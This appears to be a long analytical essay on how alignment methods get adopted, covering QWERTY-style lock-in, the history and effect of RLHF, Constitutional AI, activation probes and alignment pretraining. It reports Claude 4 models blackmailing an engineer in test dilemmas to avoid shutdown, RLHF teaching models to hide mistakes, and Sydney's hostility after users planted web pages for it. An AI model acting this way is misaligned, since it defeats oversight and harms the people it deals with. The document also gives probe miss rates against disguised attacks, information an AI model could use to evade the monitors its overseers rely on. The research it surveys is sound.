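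The QWERTY keyboard had a much smaller early lead. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the letters to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Competing designs followed, some with no typebars to jam. But when touch typing appeared late in that decade, its teachers used the QWERTY layout of the Remington company's machines. Offices then preferred the layout most typists knew, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing the layout of a new machine was becoming cheap, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too.

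David concluded that the industry had settled on "the *wrong* system". His evidence included wartime Navy experiments with August Dvorak's keyboard layout, in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior, and *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, described problems with the Navy study. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved by 75%, while eighteen who had more training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first and last test scores, and the QWERTY group's gain from the averages of its first four and last four. Averaging the first four scores alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on the layout, was the Navy's expert on such studies and, by one account,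 ran the experiment.

In a government test in the mid-1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the new layout. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of matching skill who were also training. The groups were small, but the comparison was much fairer than the Navy's. Kay (2013) went further in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finding that QWERTY and its French and German variants were efficient solutions to the problems their users faced.

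The rebuttal weakens David's claim that the market chose badly more than it weakens the idea that a small early lead can decide a contest. If two layouts are about equally good, chance or a sponsor can still decide which becomes standard. But Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that QWERTY won in open competition. In February 1889, a typist using a Caligraph, which had a different layout, typed 142 words a minute for five minutes. Six months earlier, the Remington champion had won a New York contest with 95.8. Buyers could see that other layouts were fast, and those layouts still lost. On this evidence, small leads matter most between techniques of similar quality, as the model also predicts. A few early users may therefore not be enough to get a safer method with a heavy tax adopted.

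### Neural networks and the chips that suited them

Neural networks won long after most of the field had chosen other methods. In the 2000s, most computer vision researchers designed features by hand and classified them with simpler statistical methods. A few groups, including Geoffrey Hinton's in Toronto, kept working on networks with many layers. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network, later known as AlexNet, in a contest to label photographs. The right label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.

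The groups that kept working on neural networks won by improving the method while few people used it, until its results were too good to ignore, rather than through early adoptions. Arthur's model can represent this as a jump in A's payoff. Lock-in protects a technique only against rivals whose advantage is smaller than the value of its lead, so a large enough jump overcomes it. When B leads by 120, its extra users are worth 12 to a new adopter. With natural preferences included, B is better by 10 for home makers and by 14 for warehouse makers. An improvement in A worth more than 14 therefore wins over everyone at once, without any sponsored adoptions.

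This is encouraging for a small field whose methods lost out early, but it is only one case, and many other small groups kept working on unpopular methods that never succeeded.

AlexNet also depended on hardware developed for video games. It was trained on two graphics cards, which happened to be good at the arithmetic that neural networks need. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea can also look like a failure for years if the right machines don't exist. Hooker expects the problem to get worse as manufacturers make more specialized chips, because anyone who tries an unusual idea will give up more speed.

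*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to current AI. If manufacturers design their chips around the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, other approaches could fall behind even if they would be better in the long run. The paper's example of such an approach is text diffusion, which starts from a rough version of a whole passage and refines it instead of writing one word after another.

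The hardware lottery makes some safety taxes much larger than others. A method that changes only the training data or the reward can use the same chips and software as the product it is meant to improve. A safer kind of network that runs ten times slower on those chips would need an enormous advantage to make up for it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to make them. This is a cheap way for a small group to prepare for new chips, but it can't do much to bring them about if they cost billions of dollars to develop.

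### Why research follows the larger technique

Arthur treats improvement as an automatic result of use, but researchers choose what to improve. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models this choice for clean and dirty energy. In the model, a discovery is worth more when it applies to a larger market, and a more advanced technology gives researchers more to build on. If the two technologies are close substitutes, both effects draw researchers to the one that is ahead, and its lead widens.

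Suppose robot makers spend $900 million a year on robots trained with formulas and $100 million on robots trained with human judgements. A discovery that makes a method 1% more valuable is worth about $9 million if it improves formulas and $1 million if it improves judgements. To attract researchers who care only about money, a funder has to add more than $8 million to the reward for a discovery about judgements. As that method improves, buyers switch to it and the subsidy needed shrinks. Once the method has more than half the market, these researchers prefer it without any subsidy. If the funder stops when the method has only 40%, the researchers go back to formulas and the gains may be lost.

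The model of Acemoglu and colleagues leads to the same conclusion for energy. When clean and dirty inputs are sufficiently good substitutes, temporary taxes and subsidies can redirect research permanently. Delay makes this harder because the clean technology falls further behind. In the model, the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies. *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, a later review, reports ample evidence for the premise that incentives steer research; for example, innovation responds when fuel prices rise.

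The result depends on people being willing to use one technology in place of the other. This is true of two ways of training the same robot, but not of a robot and a device that monitors it for dangerous behaviour, because a buyer wants both. As robots become more powerful, buyers may want better monitors, which makes research on monitors more profitable. Research can then move toward the lagging technology instead of away from it. Alignment researchers who want to redirect the field with a burst of funding should therefore look for safer methods that compete directly with a riskier one. They also need enough money to continue until the safer method overtakes the riskier one, which is difficult for a small field facing companies that spend billions.

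### When a few companies make most of the choices

Arthur's model has so many adopters that no single one matters. The main AI models, however, come from a handful of companies, and one company's decision can affect hundreds of millions of users. Suppose each company's choice counts for as much as ten ordinary adoptions. In the example without a tax, the contest then ends after four choices on average. A's chance of winning is 75% if the first company chooses A and 25% if it chooses B. Persuading that company to choose A instead of B therefore raises A's chance by 50 percentage points, as much as 20 sponsored adoptions would.

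A small group may therefore have more influence than the basic model suggests if the right people listen to it. It may also have less, because free trials at universities and start-ups matter little compared with a large company's choice. With so few adopters, there is also no reason to treat their preferences as random. Someone who knew what each company wanted could predict the outcome better than a formula could.

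Large companies can also look ahead, whereas Arthur's adopters consider only the present payoff. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis discuss one of Arthur's examples, in which technology A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10 and B gives 4, but B becomes better once it has more than 30 adopters. Adopters who know this, and who expect enough others to follow, will choose B from the start. Someone who owns B can also pay the first adopters to take it and recover the cost from later ones. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore think markets seldom get stuck with a technology that people know to be worse.

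Their argument is stronger for AI companies than for typists, because the companies are few and well informed. But it concerns what is good for adopters. Companies with perfect foresight would choose the technique that earns them the most, and the harm from an unsafe model may fall mainly on other people. Most published alignment methods also have no owner who would profit from subsidizing early use. David and Arthur both point out that a technology may win because everyone expects it to, so foresight can even strengthen a lead.

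Arthur's adopters also choose once and keep what they have. This assumption fits nuclear reactors, which run for decades, better than AI models, which companies replace every few months. A developer can try another method in its next model, although it may have to rebuild its data and tools. It can also combine methods, for example by training a robot on both human judgements and a formula. And if the benefits of wider use stop growing early, neither technique has to win. In the worked example, if wider use could add at most 1.5 to a technique's payoff, it would never outweigh a preference gap of 2, so home makers would keep using A and warehouse makers would keep using B.

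Secrecy also weakens lock-in. In the model, later adopters share what earlier ones learned, but AI companies keep much of what they learn secret. If each adoption adds only 0.02 to what the next adopter gains, instead of 0.1, lock-in requires a lead of 100 and takes 10,000 adopters on average. The contest stays open much longer, but a sponsored adoption adds only half a percentage point to A's chance, and offsetting a safety tax of 1 takes 50 sponsored adoptions instead of 10. An alignment group that publishes its code, data and failures increases how much each use of its method helps later adopters.

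## Did alignment researchers change AI by developing human-feedback training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best-known alignment method that developers have adopted. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and DeepMind and Anthropic also built chatbots with it. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, so if a small group of them has ever changed how companies build AI, this is the most likely example. The people involved still disagree about how different AI development would have been without those researchers.

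### How the method works

The makers of a household robot record it cleaning, then show a person two short clips at a time and ask which is better. The person needs to be able to recognize good cleaning, but doesn't have to write a rule for it or steer the robot.

The makers then train a second system, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

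P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Chess ratings similarly turn a gap in points into a chance of winning. Developers fit the reward model by making people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to each choice. If the reward model gave A a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so wrong predictions change the model most.

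Finally, the robot practises on its own. The reward model scores what it does, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The danger is that the reward model has seen only a sample of behaviour. If nobody ever judged a clip of a robot sweeping dust under a rug, the reward model may score that as cleaning, and the robot will learn to do it. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

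adjusted score = r(y) − β × ln(π_new(y) / π_start(y))

Here π_new(y) is the probability that the system now produces output y, π_start(y) is the probability before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.2 and training has made an output with a score of 3 twenty times as likely as it was, the penalty is 0.2 × ln 20 ≈ 0.6, which leaves 2.4. An output with a score of 2.5 that is no more likely than before has no penalty, so it ends up ahead despite its lower score.

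### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

People were training machines on human comparisons before alignment researchers took up the idea, and the formula used to model those preferences dates from 1952. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues cite ten earlier studies of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and describe their approach as basically the same as that of Akrour and colleagues (2012, 2014). The closest earlier systems handled simple tasks and relied on features researchers chose by hand. The 2017 team applied the idea to deep neural networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots.

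The main obstacle was human time. Such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for people to watch in full. With a reward model, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare two clips, each one or two seconds long, and most of the tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a skill that is hard to define in a formula. The team kept collecting comparisons during training because otherwise the robot could exploit mistakes in the reward model.

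The paper lists three of its six authors under DeepMind and two under OpenAI. The team presented the method as a step toward telling AI systems what people really want. Paul Christiano, the lead author, also wanted it as a foundation for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and amplification, in which people use AI helpers to judge work they couldn't judge alone. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical.

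A first attempt with language models in 2017 didn't look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that year, built up a larger team, which got RLHF working on language models in 2019. Members of OpenAI's alignment team then applied it to GPT-3, the company's largest language model at the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the result, called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised training. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, and the team used these to train the reward model.

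ChatGPT followed in November 2022. According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, it took techniques from InstructGPT and much of its code from WebGPT, a system that answered questions by browsing the internet. John Schulman, who led the work on WebGPT, mainly studied reinforcement learning but sympathized with safety concerns. He argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. By this stage, the people developing RLHF had mixed motives, and some of them might have built a chatbot regardless of their views on alignment.

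DeepMind's version also came from this group. After moving there, Irving led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that could search Google and show what it found as evidence for its answers. The paper's title, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), presents it as alignment work. Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main family of models, but doesn't describe what Gemini took from it.

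### What did the small model beat?

The most famous result in the InstructGPT paper is that a small model trained with RLHF outperformed one more than 100 times its size. Later accounts disagree about what the larger model was. Ngo's *What just happened?* describes it as a version of GPT-3 that had already received supervised training. If that were right, the result would show that RLHF is far better than supervised training.

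Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors preferred the answers of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of plain GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 got a prompt containing examples of how to follow instructions. They don't report that the small model beat a supervised 175-billion-parameter model. The confusion probably comes from the paper's main chart, which uses that supervised model as the baseline and shows how often each model's answers beat it.

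The head-to-head results for the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, separate the two effects better.

| Opponent, also with 175 billion parameters | How often people preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 with supervised training | 73% |

The last row is the relevant one for the dispute about RLHF. In the preference formula, 73% corresponds to a gap of one point, which is a clear improvement but much smaller than the headline result implies. Even that gap may overstate the method's advantage, because the supervised model learned from about 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT had the same training plus rankings for 33,000. Some of InstructGPT's advantage could come from having more human data, and a company without RLHF could have spent that money on more examples.

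Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, has also cautioned that InstructGPT may have learned the tastes of the contractors who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues partly checked for this by asking contractors who had produced none of the training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But they came from the same suppliers, so they may have had similar tastes. Ngo has since accepted that this problem could greatly reduce the 100-fold figure.

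### Would supervised training have been enough?

In early 2023 Christiano defended the decision to develop RLHF, partly by arguing that it had made less difference to ChatGPT than people assumed. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with only supervised training on good dialogues, because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, whereas earlier models were mostly for software developers. The underlying model had also improved a great deal since GPT-3, and most people hadn't noticed. Christiano looked at comparisons of two OpenAI models from 2022, one with supervised training and one with RLHF, and found real but modest differences on similar tasks.

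Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought most of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, which gave OpenAI finer control over what the chatbot would say. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said offensive things, and he expected this to be much harder to prevent by training on written examples. One reader of the exchange suggested that supervised training and RLHF might produce similar good answers but differ more in how well they prevent bad ones. A company decides whether to launch a chatbot largely based on its bad answers, so even a modest average difference between the two methods could determine whether it launches.

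Microsoft's new Bing chatbot seemed to provide a test in February 2023. Users found it sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile or unhinged. Habryka cited an outside researcher's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that supervised training had given Microsoft a chatbot it couldn't sell. Another participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply done the training badly. Sydney repeated itself a lot, but OpenAI's supervised model didn't, and neither did LaMDA, a Google chatbot from early 2022 that also had no RLHF.

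Sydney is weak evidence for either side. Nobody in the exchange had Microsoft's training records for the chatbot. Sydney also read search results, and some users planted web pages for it to find, a kind of attack that ChatGPT didn't face at the time. But the episode shows why tests on ordinary tasks can miss what matters to a company, since most of the damage came from people who were trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

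Sparrow's success overcame Demis Hassabis's doubts about RLHF. Ngo reports in *What just happened?* that Hassabis concluded, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." This is good evidence that Irving's team tried something that the head of a leading laboratory would not have backed. It is weaker evidence about how RLHF compares with supervised training, because Hassabis was comparing Sparrow with "raw networks". Like the InstructGPT result, his remark shows that RLHF was much better than no further training.

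### One week or sixteen?

Christiano and Habryka also tried to estimate how much ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of very advanced AI. Habryka guessed that its launch had the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano first called this unreasonable, because he thought Habryka meant investment in a much narrower set of companies and projects. Habryka was counting all AI spending by firms such as Google, Microsoft and Tesla, which he estimated at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano then accepted that ChatGPT might have raised the total by 2 to 5%.

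| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment because of ChatGPT | $10 billion is plausible | $10 billion |
| Effect of that money, compared with average AI investment | no separate estimate | 3 to 5 times as great |
| Time by which the launch brought advanced AI forward | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | small | at least half |

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than it first appeared. Christiano thought that the extra investment alone would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Applying Habryka's multiplier of 3 to 5 gives 3 to 10 weeks, so most of the gap comes from Habryka's belief that the new money would go more directly into building very advanced systems. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He described the multiplier as a guess, and the investment total is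 doubtful too. One reader calculated that four large companies investing $50 billion each in a year could each have hired about 55,000 people, and guessed that $50 billion was closer to the total for all the major companies.

These estimates are for the launch of ChatGPT, not for RLHF itself. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's impact, Habryka's figure becomes 4 to 8 weeks. If it was responsible for a tenth, Christiano's becomes less than three days. Christiano separately guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

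Christiano expected that even without the ChatGPT launch, people would have discovered how good language models had become by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, if not before. If GPT-4 would have set off the same rush of investment, ChatGPT only brought that rush forward by the three and a half months between the two releases. But GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF, so this argument suggests that the launch was less important without showing that RLHF was less important.

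### What has become of RLHF

The basic procedure has changed a lot since 2022, and people are no longer the only source of the reward. Anthropic began to replace some human comparisons with an AI model's judgements, and other researchers removed parts of the procedure that were expensive or difficult to run.

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. As *InstructionCP* (2024) explains, it still uses the preference formula. The score of an answer becomes the amount by which training has made it more likely:

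s(y) = β × ln(π_new(y) / π_start(y))

Suppose training has made the preferred answer four times as likely as it was and the rejected one half as likely. With β at 0.5, the gap between their scores is 0.5 × ln 8, or 1.04, and the formula gives a 74% chance that people prefer the first. Training raises this probability for every comparison in the data. Developers can do this with a fixed set of comparisons and no reinforcement learning, so it is simpler to run. A later variant replaces the comparisons with labels marking each answer as acceptable or not.

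A bigger change came with training on tasks that a computer can check. A program might run tests on code, or compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, and give the reward itself. *Relax* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, treats reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a parallel approach to RLHF. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model that this method can teach a model to reason step by step and check its own work, without human examples of either. The method suits warehouse robots, because a sensor can detect whether a box is on the right shelf, but it is less useful for cleaning a living room, because nobody has a test for good cleaning.

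RLHF is still used for tasks where no program can check the answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a language model, uses it for open-ended answers. The recipe needs no new human judgements because its developers took prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had collected for training a helpful and harmless assistant, and used an existing reward model to score the answers. They chose this over direct preference optimization so that the reward would apply to the model's current answers rather than to a fixed set of old ones. They also found that training on the full, unfiltered set of Anthropic prompts made the model noticeably worse at coding.

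### Method, date and safety

Alignment researchers clearly influenced which method companies used for the first successful chatbots. Habryka pointed out that by the end of 2022, more than two years after GPT-3 became available, Anthropic was the only laboratory besides OpenAI that had set up its own RLHF training, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. Sparrow was also trained with RLHF, but Irving, who led it, was one of the same group of alignment researchers. Google used supervised training for LaMDA, which suggests what a large company might have done without this group's influence.

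Their long-run influence on the method is harder to establish. Ouyang and colleagues cite other teams that used human feedback as a reward for dialogue, translation and story generation between 2016 and 2020. Someone would probably have combined these ideas with large language models, and Christiano never doubted it. He thought that if companies had not used RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well. Developers have not been locked into the original version either. They have replaced its algorithm, removed its reward model for some purposes and turned to automatic checks for others. Its use of a learned score has lasted best, for work that can't be checked automatically. The later methods may also have benefited from the software and experience that RLHF brought to language models, though other researchers could have developed these when they needed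 them.

Alignment researchers probably had a larger effect on when RLHF arrived. Christiano thought the person most likely to have done the work anyway was Schulman, who wanted to make useful products and already specialized in reinforcement learning. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety, so his case isn't evidence of what people outside the group would have done. An estimate that the group brought RLHF forward by a year or two seems reasonable, given how little anyone else had done by 2022. That could still have brought advanced AI forward by only days or weeks, because RLHF was one of many things that companies needed.

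Christiano wanted RLHF early so that people could start on debate and other more ambitious methods. He now considers this the weakest part of the case for his work. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3, and it needed a model about 100 times the size he had expected. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that worked with smaller models. *What just happened?* is harsher, saying that the next step essentially never came.

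InstructGPT was safer than plain GPT-3 in some ways. On a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. When it had to work from a given text, it made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when asked to be respectful. Without that request it was no less toxic than GPT-3, and when asked to be toxic it was much more so. It did no better on tests of social bias. It also usually followed harmful instructions, because Ouyang and colleagues had told their contractors to put helpfulness first during training.

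It is fairer to compare RLHF with supervised training, which companies would probably have used instead. There is little evidence that RLHF made models safer than supervised training would have. The supervised model was the least toxic of those Ouyang and colleagues tested, although people liked its answers least in that test, possibly because they were very short. If Habryka is right about Sydney, RLHF gave companies better control over how their chatbots behaved in public. That would be a benefit, and it would also mean that RLHF sped up AI more than Christiano believes.

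RLHF has a more basic limitation, because it rewards whatever the judges like. Ouyang and colleagues had asked contractors to favour answers that admitted uncertainty. When someone later asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied with a long paragraph about why nobody could accurately predict the outcome. That mistake is easy to see, but the same training can also teach a model to hide mistakes from its judges. Christiano accepts this, and argues that having such models to study is better than hoping nobody builds them.

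Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising systems that people can't easily check, replied to Ngo with a broader argument. Marks said that today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, partly because of safety work. RLHF may have contributed, but companies now combine it with so many other kinds of training and safeguards that we can't infer how much from the models' good behaviour. For the original change from supervised training to RLHF, the evidence that people preferred the answers is much stronger than the evidence that the models became safer.

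## Why were some alignment methods adopted and others dropped?

RLHF may have succeeded because it improved the product, because some of the people who developed it worked at the companies that used it, or because it was ready when language models became good enough to sell. Alignment researchers have proposed many other methods. AI companies have adopted some, borrowed parts of others and ignored the rest, so comparing the methods may show which of RLHF's advantages mattered.

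One obvious difference between the adopted and dropped methods is the safety tax, which has four parts: computing, engineering work, lost performance and delay. Suppose a household-robot company with sales of $600 million a year is considering a safer training method. The extra computing costs $1 million, and six months of work by three engineers costs another $600,000. If the robot cleans slightly worse as a result and sales fall by 1%, the company loses $6 million a year in revenue. A month's delay postpones $50 million of sales, and competitors may take some of them permanently. Researchers who report only a method's computing cost can therefore miss most of its safety tax.

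Some of these costs recur. A developer pays for extra training data once per model, but pays for a monitor that checks every request for as long as people use the model. The tax can be negative if a method saves more labour than it requires.

### Written principles in place of human labels

Anthropic's Constitutional AI trains a model on written principles, with another model supplying much of the feedback. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model trained only to be helpful. They gave it prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, then told it to criticize each answer according to a principle and rewrite it. After several rounds, they trained a model on the final versions. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human labels for harm in an otherwise ordinary RLHF procedure,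 while people still labeled answers for helpfulness.

Constitutional AI needed about ten principles, whereas RLHF typically used tens of thousands of human labels. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels about harm. The comparison somewhat favoured Constitutional AI, because the people who produced the old labels had rewarded evasive answers, while those who judged the results were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. But companies also want fewer evasive answers. Anthropic's previous assistant often refused controversial questions and could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable request.

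The safety tax was low and may have been negative. Anthropic had to pay for the computing behind the critiques and comparisons, but it saved on labelling and got a more useful assistant. It could also change a principle without the delay of collecting new labels. Bai and colleagues warned, however, that automating supervision could make the decisions behind a model's training harder to see.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company has trained Claude models with the method since 2023. The previous constitution listed separate principles, while the current one, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Claude models use the current document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. Other developers can copy the text freely.

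In tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of a model using tools. They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took the harmful option in three such tests.

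| Extra training | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The method in the last row is the most useful to a developer. It needed one twenty-eighth of the data, and because the advice looked nothing like the test, the model is less likely to have learned only how to pass it. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

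### Reading a model's internal activity

A fairly simple interpretability method, the probe, has reached a major product. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while processing a text to estimate whether the text has some property, such as asking for help with a crime. It costs very little to run because the main model has already computed those numbers. Having a second language model read every request instead could double the cost of the service if that model is as capable as the first.

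Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The simplest probe scores each token and takes the average:

score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

The simple probe scores each token j using xⱼ, the list of numbers at a middle layer of the model for that token, and w, a list of weights the probe learns, then averages the scores. Averaging fails when a short attack is buried in a long prompt. If ten neighbouring tokens score 5 and the other 99,990 score −1, the average is −0.9994, so the prompt looks harmless. The probe that DeepMind selected takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest, here 5. The simple probe missed 99% of attacks in long prompts, and the selected one missed 3%. Training an older design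 on long prompts also worked, but multiplied the training cost by 22.

| Monitor | Overall error | Ordinary short requests flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 33.9% |
| Selected probe | 2.6% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Simple probe | 6.2% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 47.6% |

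The overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary use ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the team wanted almost no false alarms. A probe can therefore have a low overall error and still miss many attacks. The selected probe missed more than 40% of the disguised attacks, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt.

The probe's great advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. The team also tried using the probe for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. These findings informed Google's use of probes in Gemini products.

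Google adopted these probes to stop misuse by customers, so they are a success for safety research more than for alignment. They also take continuing engineering work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe built for one model and one policy, and explains that extending it to biological weapons would require new data, rules and tests. Its experiments don't cover models that deliberately try to evade monitoring, the case that matters most for alignment.

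### A method designed to be easy to adopt

Language models learn from a great deal of writing about AI, including stories in which it turns on people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that a model asked to act as an AI assistant might imitate what it had read. To test this, they trained small models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, changing only the text about AI. In one version, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well.

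Each test question described a situation and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The team wrote synthetic documents about situations like those in the first set of questions, but not about situations like those in the second.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
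| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second set suggests that the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The difference also lasted through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But after the same later training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary model, which doesn't fit the simple explanation.

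Capability scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, averaged over seven tests. The average for the model given the documents throughout training fell from 49% to 45%, and its score on one set of science questions fell from 85% to 74%. Adding the documents only near the end reduced the average loss to about 2 points and kept most of the benefit. The team could afford only one run of each version, so some of these differences may be chance.

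Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to use a safety method if it is simple to add and does little harm to performance. Their method needs no new algorithm or type of network, doesn't require developers to filter the rest of their data, and can be applied to an existing model.

Anthropic now trains Claude on similar documents, but this isn't clear evidence that Tice's paper influenced the company. Kutasov and colleagues say Claude's alignment improved starting with Opus 4.5. Tice's team used that model to write its test questions, so Anthropic had probably begun changing its training before the paper appeared.

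It is also unclear how well the idea works in the strongest models. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that earlier studies hadn't tested it at that scale, after extensive reasoning training, or in realistic tasks where a model acts on its own. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and cites one finding that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training. But Anthropic trained two open models on documents about the behaviour it wanted, then on examples, and misaligned choices fell from 68% to 5% in one and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

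### Methods that companies rarely use

Christiano hoped to build debate and amplification on RLHF. Debate relies on a judge recognizing a flaw that one AI system points out in another's argument, even if the judge couldn't have found it alone. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by having several copies of a model work on parts of it. Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with this better model.

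Both methods take a lot of computation and labour. If two debaters make three arguments each, the developer has to generate six texts for one judgement, and someone has to read them all. No leading company has announced using either as its main training method.

Parts of amplification have nevertheless come into use. Anthropic has a model criticize and rewrite an answer, then trains a model to produce the improved version directly. Much as in amplification, the extra work creates better training data. For the advice data in *Teaching Claude Why*, leaving out the final rewrite raised harmful choices from about 1% to 19%. The important difference from Christiano's plan is that a model does the judging, rather than a person with AI help. Research on the original aim also continues. Silva and Oduro found 113 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on supervising systems that are hard for people to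 check.

Another approach is to infer people's values from their behaviour. A household robot might watch its owner and work out that they care more about an heirloom than about dust. But behaviour reflects mistakes as well as values. If the owner leaves dirty dishes out overnight, they may like it that way or may just be tired, and the robot can't tell which without some theory of human error. RLHF uses a much narrower version of this approach, since it infers preferences from comparisons that people make for that purpose.

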